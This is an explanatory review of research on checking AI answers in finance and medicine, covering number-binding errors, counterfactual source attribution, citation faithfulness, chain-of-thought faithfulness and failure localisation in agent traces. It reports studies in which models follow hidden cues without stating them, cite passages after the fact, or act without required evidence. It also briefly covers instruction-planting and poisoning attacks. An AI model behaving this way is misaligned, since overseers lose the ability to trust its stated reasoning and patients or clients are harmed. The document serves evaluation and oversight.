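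A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims scored by the repaired software. The analyst's binding pass rate, adjusted to represent all the scored claims, was 88.0%, close to the software's 90.6%. The software was less reliable on group holdings. Of 14 sampled group claims that it had passed on binding, the analyst judged 11 wrong, so the true pass rates for group holdings are probably even lower than those in the table.

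Some of the errors occurred because the search failed. In a separate test with standard queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for only 57% of questions overall and 10% of questions about a manager's three largest positions. A system that can keep searching might do better.

### Checking against tagged data

US companies tag the numbers in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL. The tags identify each number's accounting concept, period and unit, so software can look up most of the details that establish what the number measures.

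*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check answers. A language model first identifies the quantities, periods and units the question calls for. A program then takes the values from the tags, not from the answer, and takes the formula from the question, from sums declared in the filing, or from written definitions. The program accepts the answer if it follows from the values and formula, rejects it if it conflicts with them, and abstains if a value or the formula cannot be established.

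VeriFin accepted no answers known to be wrong in tests with six models and three sets of questions. The most informative test used 600 answers from a fairly weak model, Qwen3-30B. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and rejected 231 wrong ones, but it also rejected 63 correct ones and abstained on two. A language model acting as judge accepted only 166 correct answers, along with 87 wrong ones. Accepting no wrong answers means much less for GPT-5.5, which got only three of the 600 questions wrong.

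The 600 questions also suited the method, because the researchers built them from the same kind of declared sums that VeriFin uses to find formulas. When tested on 67 questions from FinanceBench, an older benchmark, VeriFin abstained on 18% to 51% of answers, depending on the model, even though the researchers had added 19 definitions for that benchmark.

A checker can make binding errors too. In one case VeriFin rejected a correct answer for the 2025 financial year after comparing it with data for 2026. If the answer and the check rest on the same misreading of the question, the checker could accept a wrong answer. VeriFin also depends on XBRL, which Form 13F doesn't use, so it would not have caught the Point72 error.

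### Checking small claims one by one

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks the text of an answer without relying on tags. The system splits the answer into small claims and sorts them into six types, such as claims about a value, a date or a calculation. For a stated value, it extracts the number, unit, period and entity and compares them with a table cell. For a calculated value, it identifies the formula, finds the inputs and repeats the calculation.

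FinGround scored 91.4% on F1, a measure that is high only if a checker both catches most errors and raises few false alarms. It did worse when the wrong number was close to the right one, catching only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the truth. ExxonMobil's two debt figures are within this range, differing by about 1.3%. Binding errors can easily produce near misses because the wrong row is often next to the right one and measures something similar.

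In a four-week trial of FinGround at a financial firm, 24 analysts found table references far more useful than paragraph references, because they could check a table reference in seconds. Their favourite feature was the explanation of how an answer conflicted with its source, such as $4.8 billion in the answer but $4.2 billion in the source. The analysts also flagged 27 errors that FinGround had missed, more than half of them in calculations.

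FinGround gives each claim a single verdict, so a reviewer can't tell from the verdict alone whether the digits or the binding are wrong. Its comparison also has no separate field for scope. Guo and colleagues warn that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the retrieved source. If a system retrieves one firm's report instead of the group's, the checker may also compare the answer with the wrong report.

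### Scoring tool calls and audits

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) assesses whole sequences of tool calls. It tested 13 models across 800 financial tasks and 247 tools, and scored each run on nine measures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.90 out of 1 for choosing the right tools, but only 3.23 out of 5 for using the information they returned and 2.65 out of 5 for the correctness of its final answers.

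This shows that a sensible-looking list of tool calls proves little. FinTrace's score for tool choice compares the tools used with those in a reference run, so calling the right tool for the wrong year may not lower it. The dosing run could get full marks on this score because it used the same tools a good run would use. FinTrace's other measures might catch the error, but none checks what each number refers to.

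Efficiency scores can mislead even more. Qwen-3.5-9B scored only 0.11 for choosing tools but a perfect 1.0 for both avoiding repeated calls and using few steps, because it did so little that it had few chances to waste a step.

*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit task with 67 cases. The system must find a number that a company reported, then recalculate it from related figures in the same filing. The best of 30 combinations of model and controlling program got both right in 54.7% of cases. None of its failures came from giving the wrong reported number. It got the recalculation wrong in 39.8% of cases, and the rest of its failures were answers in an invalid format.

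Systems may find the reported number so reliably in the audit task because each case specifies the filing, concept and period. NumTrace leaves more of that for the system to work out. The audit task is therefore a good test of whether a system can rebuild a figure from its parts, but a weaker test of whether it would choose the right figure unaided. Its checks also stop at the first failure, so a case marked as a format error may also contain a wrong calculation.

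### Checking a tool call

A calculator can do the arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) rechecked medical calculations by GPT-4o, now an old model. Its accuracy was 62.7% when only the final answer had to be close, but 43.6% when the formula, the patient's values and the arithmetic all had to be right as well. Part of the drop came from a stricter rounding rule. The paper describes errors such as using yesterday's creatinine and reading a value in micromoles per litre as if it were in milligrams per decilitre.

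Giving GPT-4o the correct formula and having it run its calculations as code raised its accuracy on equation-based questions from 43.9% to 64.4%. Code removes arithmetic mistakes, but it will still produce a result if given the wrong creatinine value.

The same five checks apply to almost any tool call:

| Check | How it can fail | The dosing run |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool | The system requests growth in income instead of income | The calculator uses the intended formula |
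| Right inputs | The system looks up a company with a similar name | Age, weight and creatinine all come from this man's record |
| Right units | The system enters thousands of dollars as dollars | Years, kilograms and mg/dL are correct |
| Current data | The system applies a version of a law that has lapsed | The creatinine is from last year, and the record has a newer one |
| Result read correctly | The system treats a failed search as proof that no such case exists | It correctly compares 50 mL/min with the label's threshold of 40 |

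By NumTrace's standards, the claim that the man's clearance is 50 passes on value, because the system copied the creatinine correctly, but fails on binding, because the creatinine is from the wrong date. The entity, concept and unit are correct.

Seeing both results also gives the doctor reason to reconsider the choice of tool. Wang, Xia and colleagues list the Cockcroft-Gault formula as the wrong choice for a patient with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The man's creatinine has risen from 1.0 to 1.5 since last year, but these two results don't show whether it rose gradually or within the past few days. If it is still rising, even the corrected clearance of 33 may be too high.

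Software can do some of these checks during the run. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a clinical calculator that returns its inputs and calculation steps, and flags implausible values or inconsistent units. Such a tool should catch a unit error in the dosing case. A creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 micromoles per litre, and entering 133 as mg/dL would give a clearance of about 0.4 mL/min. But the tool would accept last year's value of 1.0 mg/dL, because that is an ordinary result. To catch it, the calculator would have to require the date of each blood test or check the record for a newer result.

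### What to check first

In NumTrace, 64% of the right-number errors involved the wrong concept, 13% the wrong period, and 12% the wrong entity or scope. Only about 2% of all scored claims had a value error. A reviewer with little time should therefore check what a number refers to before checking its digits. The proportions may well differ in medicine, where doctors repeat the same test many times and the date deserves more suspicion. A reasonable order is:

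1. Find the number that decides the answer. In the dosing case this is the clearance, because the dose depends on whether it is above or below 40.
2. Trace it back to the original entry and read the date, name and row label. Look for a newer result or a fuller total.
3. Compare the tool's inputs with that entry, including the units.
4. Check that the answer uses the result correctly, for example by comparing it with the right threshold.
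5. Check that the tool suits the case. This can come earlier if the tool is unfamiliar.
6. Check the copying and arithmetic last, or leave them to software.

The doctor would find the dosing error at the second step. Correcting it also shows how much the other inputs matter. With a creatinine of 1.5, the formula gives a clearance below 40 for any weight under 72 kg. The chart lists the man's weight as 60 kg, so the half dose would still be right if he had gained 10 kg since that measurement.

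## Testing whether the evidence and the stated reasoning shaped the answer

To find out whether one source, tool result or piece of reasoning affected an answer, someone has to change it, run the system again, and see whether the answer changes. Comparing the answer with its sources doesn't show whether they had any effect on it.

### Changing one thing and running again

In the dosing case, changing last year's creatinine from 1.0 to 1.5 halves the recommended dose, but only if the engineer reruns every step after the change. If the replay reuses the stored calculator result, the model receives a creatinine of 1.5 alongside the old clearance of 50, compares the 50 with the threshold as before, and recommends the full dose. Creatinine would then seem not to affect the dose, but only because the clearance was still the one calculated from the old value.

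Replacing an item usually reveals more than removing it. Without any creatinine result, the system might search again, ask the doctor or assume a typical value, and none of these would show how the 1.0 affected the dose. If the label is deleted and the advice stays the same, the model probably learned the dosing rule in training, but it may still have followed the label when it had one. Changing the label's threshold from 40 to 60 is a better test. At a clearance of 50, a model that follows the label will now recommend the half dose, while a model that relies on its training will still recommend the full one.

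The change also has to be large enough. A creatinine of 1.2, for example, would leave the dose alone.

A tool call in the trace is weak evidence that its result affected the answer. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that answer questions about images by writing and running code. In one example, an agent asked what a glove in a street photo was made of wrote code that only displayed the same photo again, then answered. A model without tools got it right on the first try. The researchers took the problems each agent had solved with tools and gave them, without tools, to the same agent and to a separate text-only model. Of the first agent's problems, 93% were also solved by at least one of these two models. For the second agent, the figure was 96%.

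They also edited finished runs. When they kept one agent's code but blanked out the result, 90% of its answers to questions about everyday scenes stayed right or stayed wrong. When they kept the result and deleted the code, 83% did. That agent's answers apparently depended more on having made a call than on what the call returned, though the other agent did not show this pattern. The finding may not carry over to patient records, because an image model already has the photo, while any model has to look up a patient's creatinine.

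### When two sources say the same thing

Removing one item at a time fails when another item contains the same information. Suppose a hospital guideline repeats the label's dosing rule, and the system recommends the full dose with these probabilities:

| Sources the model receives | Probability of the full dose |
|---|---|
| Label and guideline | 0.9 |
| Label only | 0.9 |
| Guideline only | 0.9 |
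| Neither | 0.2 |

Removing either the label or the guideline alone changes nothing, so each source appears to have no influence. But removing both lowers the probability by 0.7.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by adding the sources one at a time in every possible order. It credits each source with the average change in probability when that source arrives. For source i out of n,

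φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, |S| is the number of sources in the set, and v is the probability of the answer when only those sources are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

Two sources can be added in two orders. The label raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, a change of 0.7, if it comes first, and changes nothing if it comes second. Its average contribution is therefore 0.35, and the guideline's is the same. The two values add up to 0.7, the total effect of having both sources.

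A Shapley value is a share of the credit, so a value of 0.35 for the label does not mean that removing the label would lower the probability by 0.35. The share shrinks as more documents repeat the same information. If ten documents all repeated the rule, each would get 0.07, and someone looking for the most influential source might overlook them all. Grouping the copies first and removing them together helps.

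The exact calculation also requires many calls to the model. With 20 passages there are 2²⁰ possible sets, about a million, and each needs at least one call. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the idea to single tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and even one page contains hundreds of them.

### Cheaper estimates

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs less computation. Software repeatedly removes random groups of sources and records how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits the results with a simple model in which each source adds or subtracts a fixed amount. These amounts are estimates of each source's influence. The method assumes that only a few sources matter, so it favours fits in which most sources get zero.

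In the example of the label and the guideline, an ordinary straight-line fit to all four combinations gives each source 0.35, the same as its Shapley value. But the fitted model predicts a probability of 1.075 with both sources, which is impossible, and 0.375 with neither, where the true figure is 0.2. A model that adds up separate effects can't represent a case where either source is enough. Fitting the logarithm of the odds keeps the predictions between 0 and 1 but doesn't solve this problem, which gets worse with more copies. If ten documents repeat the rule and each random removal drops about half of them, all ten will be missing only once in 1,024 tries on average, so the fit will probably show no effect for any of them.

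*ContextCite* suggests using its scores to check generated statements, cut material that doesn't help, and detect poisoning attacks, in which someone plants text in a source to steer the answer.

The result also depends on which probability the software measures. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is about 7 in 10 billion, and rewording an unimportant sentence can change the product as much as changing the dose does. For a prescriber, the more useful measure is the probability of "full" alone, at the point where the answer gives the dose.

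Later methods mostly aim for speed. Some reuse the model's intermediate calculations from one removal to the next, some test large blocks of text before small ones, and some use a smaller model as a stand-in. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that such shortcuts come with no guarantee of accuracy for modern models. Their own algorithm, released in November, estimates the effect of removing each token, for all tokens at once. To get every estimate within an error of about ε, it needs a number of model calls proportional to

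√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of calls, but that number doesn't grow with the length of the input. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that gets the same kind of information from the model can do substantially better.

The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions among many pieces of text fade quickly as more pieces are involved. The evidence that real models behave this way comes from Llama-3.2-1B, which is tiny by current standards. The algorithm also needs access to the model's internal calculations, because it gradually reduces the strength of tokens instead of deleting them. And it estimates the effect of removing one item from the full input, so it would correctly report zero for both the label and the guideline.

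### Do citations follow the evidence?

Wallat and colleagues were the first to measure post-rationalized citations. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite its sources. After the model had answered a question using five passages, they copied a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, into a different passage and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else, and 12% if it came from an unrelated document. The often-quoted "up to 57%" is the highest of these three figures.

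In their reproduction, dated September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan added a control by measuring how often a model cites the passage with nothing planted in it and subtracting that rate from the rate after planting. The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. With nothing planted, their model cited all of these passages, because the researchers had chosen ones it was already citing. After planting, it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in the answer, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control.

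For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because taking the planted words out restores the original input and the model, which ran without randomness, gives its original answer. This test produced the figure of about one claim in seven on two of the Wikipedia-based question sets, and 9% on the third. The control therefore doesn't explain why the figure is so much lower than 57%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those where the planted words didn't come back, but this can explain only part of the drop. Even if the words had come back in just 60% of answers, counting only those would raise 14% to about 23%. The rest probably comes from the use of a 7-billion-parameter model and other differences in the set-up.

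On a fourth set, based on ordinary web text, the rate was only 2.9%. These rates may not apply to a hospital's clinical notes.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully, though the study could only detect a change of about seven percentage points and may have missed a smaller improvement. One agent did worse on the web text, at 5.9%. Training did not reward the agents for citing the passage a sentence was based on. However, the agents received five fixed passages and might cite differently when they run their own searches.

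Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of the planting test. Once someone has added the words to a passage, the passage does contain them, so citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how many cases fit that reading. The test also moves only the citation. To learn whether the answer came from the cited source, one has to change the relevant fact in the source, as with the label's threshold. Wallat and colleagues propose this as a second test but did not run it.

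van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it decided whether to cite. They gave it the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal calculations from one run into the other. If copying a part brings a missing citation back, or makes one disappear, that part helps to control citing.

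The model's decision whether to add a citation depended heavily on matching names. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", early parts of the model linked "Uganda" in the question to "Uganda" in the document, and later parts used that link to make the decision. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the citation may come from a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two are separate. They studied one small model with one document at a time. Boosting the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, which is good evidence that they had found the right parts, but not that the restored citations were faithful.

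### Do models report what swayed them?

A model's stated reasoning, often called its chain of thought, would be a convenient explanation if it were faithful, but early tests suggested that it often wasn't. Wang's *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to questions in 2023 and found that models acted on them without mentioning them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models built for long reasoning revealed their use of a planted hint in only 1% to 20% of cases.

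*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) cites an August 2025 reply by the evaluation group METR. The reply's main point is its title, "CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness". For example, suppose that in the dosing case a colleague's note in the chart recommends the full dose and sways the model, and the stated reasoning omits the note but includes "creatinine 1.0, last year". The reasoning isn't faithful, but a doctor who reads it can still catch the error. However, the doctor can't conclude that a reason played no part just because the text omits it.

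Results also depend heavily on how they are measured. Wang had language models play poker and compared the decision in their stated reasoning with the move they made. When software extracted the decision from phrases such as "best to call", Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself 26% of the time. When the model had to write its decision on a labelled line, the rate was 0.7%. The software had often extracted an option that the model mentioned and then rejected.

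Wang's models did what they said they would do, but their decisions didn't always follow from their reasoning. In a further test, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in, the rule for choosing a move, and its decision. In one case it gave its chance as 42% and the minimum as 16.7%. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of the errors Wang could classify were of this kind, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. In DeepSeek-Reasoner, they made up only 8% of classifiable errors.

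Reviewers can look for this kind of fault without running anything again. If a dosing system's output lists clearance as 50 and the threshold for reducing the dose as 40, but recommends a reduced dose "to be safe", a reviewer can see from the text that the recommendation contradicts the figures.

Newer models still vary widely in faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young tested 12 open models in 2026 and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The same paper describes experiments in which training on correct answers kept accuracy steady but lowered the faithfulness of the reasoning by 10 to 14 points. That is worse than what Khan and Bhuyan found for citations, where such training mostly made no difference.

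The most relevant recent test for systems that search is Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. Most earlier tests put a hint in the user's message. Gema and colleagues put the same hint either there or in a tool result. The hint revealed which way the user leaned on a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Sometimes it was a plain summary of the user's leaning, and sometimes it was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that leaning. The test covered 15 open models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

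Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow the user's leaning while the reasoning doesn't record a decision to do so:

unreported = followed × (1 − reported)

If half of the answers follow the leaning, and this is mentioned in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow it without any mention in the reasoning.

For every model, the unreported share was higher when the text arrived in a tool result, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Models also reported their decision less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw material. Both conditions are normal in professional work, where the system finds a remark in a patient's chart or a client's email that nobody has summarised.

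Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models got worse at reporting the user's own message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

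Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rate how far each answer was tailored to the user. Its ratings scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the stated reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02, and made no clear difference when the text came from a tool.

These results concern opinions, not facts such as laboratory values. Another model judged whether the reasoning reported the decision, and a second judge gave every model a higher reporting rate on the same transcripts. The main results went in the same direction with both judges, so the comparison between tool results and user messages is more reliable than the exact percentages.

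### Correcting the reasoning and moving the last step into a tool

A doctor who finds a wrong entry in a system's checklist may want to correct it and let the system finish. This works only if the rest of the answer follows from the checklist. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Breaking the Chain*, using 12 open models and four tasks. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then giving the total. The checklist determines the total, so when the researchers flip an item, they know what the new total should be.

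One study measured how often a model's answer matched its own checklist, and how often it matched both before and after an edit to the checklist. If the model works from the checklist, the two figures should be about the same. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was lower by an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points. The largest drop came in predicting what a short program would output. There, the biggest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its written working 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It could probably work out the output from the program itself, so the edited working made little difference.

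The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is unfortunate for expert reviewers, who will mostly be making corrections. Stronger instructions to follow the edited version had mixed results. Training on examples of following edits worked better, but not on every task. For one model, it raised the stricter figure from 52% to 73% in grading but left it at around 30% in fact-checking.

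Somov and colleagues then had a tool do the last calculation instead of the model. The model still wrote the checklist, but it had to send the items to the tool, which computed the total, and the tool's result counted as the answer. Across the eight models tested, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 points in most cases. It stayed large for two small models in the grading task, at 26 and 18 points, because they had trouble writing a correct tool call.

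The experiment shows that corrections take effect reliably when software calculates the result from the corrected items. The models may still not have relied on their checklists, since they only had to copy the items into a tool call and couldn't overrule the result. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models found the calculation hard, but that in the programming task the models bypassed their written working. The tool addresses both problems at once, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment also didn't cover systems in which the model writes the final text after the tool returns, as in the dosing run.

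A developer could still use the same design for dosing, with software that compares the clearance with the threshold and sets the dose. A doctor who changed the creatinine to 1.5 would then get the half dose every time. But the software would also set the full dose every time if nobody replaced last year's value of 1.0.

### Acting after the evidence is gone

Some systems take actions as well as give advice, such as issuing a refund or updating a record. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents obtain the evidence that would justify an action before they take it. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent should check that this particular charge is a duplicate and is eligible for a refund. An agent that only looks up a different charge of the same amount has not met this requirement.

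The main test covered five models, each with two controlling programs. The agents were weak at judging whether they had enough evidence to act. In tasks that called for a single action, between 37% and 67% of the attempts to act came before the agent had all the required evidence. When the agents had it, nine of the ten combinations of model and program acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

The researchers then ran a removal test on 43 of these tasks with three of the combinations, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. They made one decisive record unavailable and changed nothing else. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, so the record had some influence, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the missing record, so a list of its tool calls would have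 looked thorough.

In 22 of the tasks, the researchers also changed the record so that it ruled the action out, which reduced actions by 55 to 70 points. These agents apparently responded more strongly to a record that ruled out the action than to a missing record. In the dosing case, the equivalent would be a system that lowers the dose when it finds a creatinine of 1.5 but gives the full dose when the search for creatinine returns nothing.

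Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. They acted less often when the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks. The experiment doesn't explain why this reassurance made them act less often rather than more.

An action taken without the required evidence may still be correct, since the charge may really have been a duplicate. As Lin and colleagues state, their method establishes only what information the agent had obtained, not what the model relied on internally. But if an agent takes the same action with and without the decisive record, a reviewer can't cite that record as the reason for the action.

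### What the tests cost and where they fail

The main drawback is that the test needs repeated runs. Output can vary by chance, so the engineer has to compare how often the original and the edited version each give the answer in question. If the full dose appears in 90% of original runs and 20% of edited ones, ten runs of each will usually reveal the difference. If the true rates are 90% and 80%, the engineer needs about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

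Testing every source soon becomes impractical. If an answer draws on 20 retrieved passages, running the system ten times without each passage and ten times with all of them takes 210 runs, and these would still miss the effect of passages that duplicate each other. Testing only the one or two items that decide the answer is more sensible. Developers can do this routinely on a sample of cases, and a lender can do it for refusals before writing to the applicants.

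Edited inputs can also be unnatural. If an engineer changes the creatinine to 1.5 but leaves a chart note that calls the man's kidney function normal, the model may react more to the contradiction than to the number. Somov and colleagues suggest that models may treat an edited checklist that conflicts with the original question as an input error. The engineer can reduce this problem by changing related details together, or by using a real record from a similar patient with a higher creatinine. Removing a document is less artificial, because real searches sometimes find nothing.

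Fewer tests are possible on closed models. An outsider can't look inside them as van Dort and Heuss did with Llama, or use the algorithm from Liaw and colleagues. Suppliers often hide the full reasoning or show only a summary, so a reviewer can't edit a step and let the model continue from it. Most of the studies of stated reasoning described here used open models for this reason, and their results may not hold for the closed models that many hospitals and firms use. If the supplier doesn't reveal the probability of each token, a tester can estimate the effect of a source only by counting how often each answer appears over many runs.

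A hospital that controls the tools can still replace the creatinine value when the model is closed. It only has to make the tool return 1.5 instead of 1.0 and read the new answer. If the supplier runs the searches on its own servers, the hospital needs either a test patient whose record it can edit or the supplier's agreement to run the test.

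## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A hospital that finds a wrong dose in an AI answer has to work out whether to fix the search, the calculator call, the use of the label or the final wording. The step that looks wrong is often not where the mistake began, because a mistake can pass through several sound steps before anyone could notice it.

### The first wrong step, the first visible one and the decisive one

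The first wrong step in a run is the earliest one that contains a mistake. The error becomes visible at the first step where a reader of the trace could notice it. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right.

In the original dosing run, the search for creatinine is both the first wrong step and the decisive one. If the system had also misread the man's weight at the start, as 62 kg instead of 60, that would be the first wrong step, but the search would still be the decisive one. Suppose the trace also omits the dates of the blood tests.

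| Step | What is wrong | Clearance after correcting only this step | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the weight | 62 kg instead of 60 | 50 | Full (wrong) |
| Search for creatinine | Last year's 1.0 instead of this week's 1.5 | About 34 | Half (right) |
| Call the calculator | Both inputs are wrong | About 33 | Half (right) |
| Retrieve the label | Nothing | About 52 | Full (wrong) |
| Write the answer | An outdated clearance appears as the current one | Not recalculated | Half (right), if someone rewrites it |

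The weight lookup comes first but doesn't affect the dose. The creatinine search is the decisive step. The problem becomes visible only in the answer, where a doctor can compare the stated clearance with this week's result. A developer who tried to fix it at the answer step might tell the model to word its answers more carefully, but the next patient would still get the wrong dose.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real run with a similar pattern. A group of agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, one agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but the mistake became apparent only at step 11. A small model that read the trace attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. Claude Sonnet 4 suggested that step 6 had a deeper cause, and a model trained to locate such mistakes identified step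 2.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the decisive step formally. In slightly simplified notation:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

Here y(τ) is the answer from run τ, y* is the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run after someone corrects step t and the system redoes every later step.

The definition works badly when two faults are each enough to spoil the answer. Suppose the system uses the right weight but takes last year's creatinine and misreads the label's threshold of 40 as 30. Correcting only the creatinine gives a clearance of 33, which is above 30, so the man still gets the full dose. Correcting only the threshold leaves the clearance at 50, which is above 40, so the answer is still wrong. Under the definition, then, neither fault counts as the step where the run went wrong. The last step does, because writing "half" there corrects the answer.

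### Checking the trace against rules

One way to find the faulty step is to write rules for what a good run should do. A rule might require every laboratory value in a dose calculation to be less than a month old. The checker goes through the run, marks each step that breaks a rule, and reports the earliest. Ordinary software could apply the rule about dates and would flag step 1 of the dosing run. Vaguer rules need a person or a model to apply them. Rules catch only the mistakes someone thought of, and a step that broke a rule may not have affected the answer.

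Chaduvula and colleagues applied six general rules to 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. GPT-5 read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked each rule as kept or broken. One rule required the agent to track the state of the task consistently, for example by not relying on a booking detail that had since changed. The agent broke this rule in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, or 2.7 times as often. Those percentages correspond to these counts:

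| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent tracking | 10 | 6 |
| Consistent tracking | 9 | 25 |

The paper's table of overall results lists 22 failures and 28 successes for the same benchmark, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

Even an exact ratio would not explain why a particular run failed. Six of the 16 runs with inconsistent tracking succeeded, and nine of the 34 runs without it failed. If the 16 runs had tracked consistently and failed at the same rate as the other 34, about four of them would still have failed (16 × 9/34), but we can't tell from the counts which four of the ten failures those are. Inconsistent tracking may not have caused the other six failures either. A difficult request could make an agent both lose track and fail, and a run that is already failing may go on longer, giving the agent more chances to lose track.

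The pattern did not recur on a second benchmark of 33 web tasks, where the ratio was 0.90, but only two of those runs succeeded, too few for a comparison.

Counting successful attacks by route can give a misleading picture of which route is most dangerous. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined attacks that plant instructions in material an agent will read. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the classified test cases used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour it aimed at, the data showed no clear difference between routes.

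Chaduvula and colleagues also tested feature attribution on the airline runs. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no values, one per rule, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. They then used SHAP to score how much each rule affected the prediction. The rule that actions should fit the user's goal scored highest, at 0.47, followed by consistent tracking and correct tool calls, both about 0.42. The researchers conclude that applying the rules to a run's trace can diagnose that run, which these scores cannot do.

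The comparison was uneven because SHAP received only the six values and could not have pointed to a step. The study also reports no comparison with steps that people had marked as faulty, so we don't know how often the rules lead to the right step. Some broken rules did little harm, since the agent broke the rule on correct tool calls more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%).

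### Having a model read the trace

A reviewer can also give the whole trace to a language model and ask which step went wrong. This needs no rules or rerun, but the model's answer does not prove the cause. Three tests have measured how often these answers match the labels.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses 148 traces from research questions and programming tasks. People with experience of debugging software marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The models being tested had to find all the errors, not just the one that made the answer wrong. About 42% of the errors were formatting mistakes or ignored instructions, many of them minor, so a model could do fairly well on TRAIL and still miss the decisive error.

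Zhang and colleagues tested their trained model on the Who&When benchmark, where the task is to find the decisive step. The task is the same in AgentHallu, which has 693 runs, 443 of them with wrong answers.

| Test | Best model | Correct location |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% |
| TRAIL, programming tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | AgenTracer-8B | 20.7% |
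| Who&When, automatically built systems | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% |
| AgentHallu | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The Who&When figures are for models that did not see the correct answer, since a reviewer seldom has it. With the correct answer, AgenTracer-8B reached 42.9% on the automatically built systems. On the hand-built systems, its lead over Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 19.0%, is tiny. Judging by the percentages, that set probably has only 58 runs, in which case AgenTracer-8B was right on 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11.

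On TRAIL, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified both the location and the type of error in only 18.3% of cases for research questions and 5.0% for programming tasks. Length was part of the difficulty, as the average programming trace had more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process traces of that size. On the much shorter runs in AgentHallu, GPT-5's accuracy also fell with length, from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of 11 or more.

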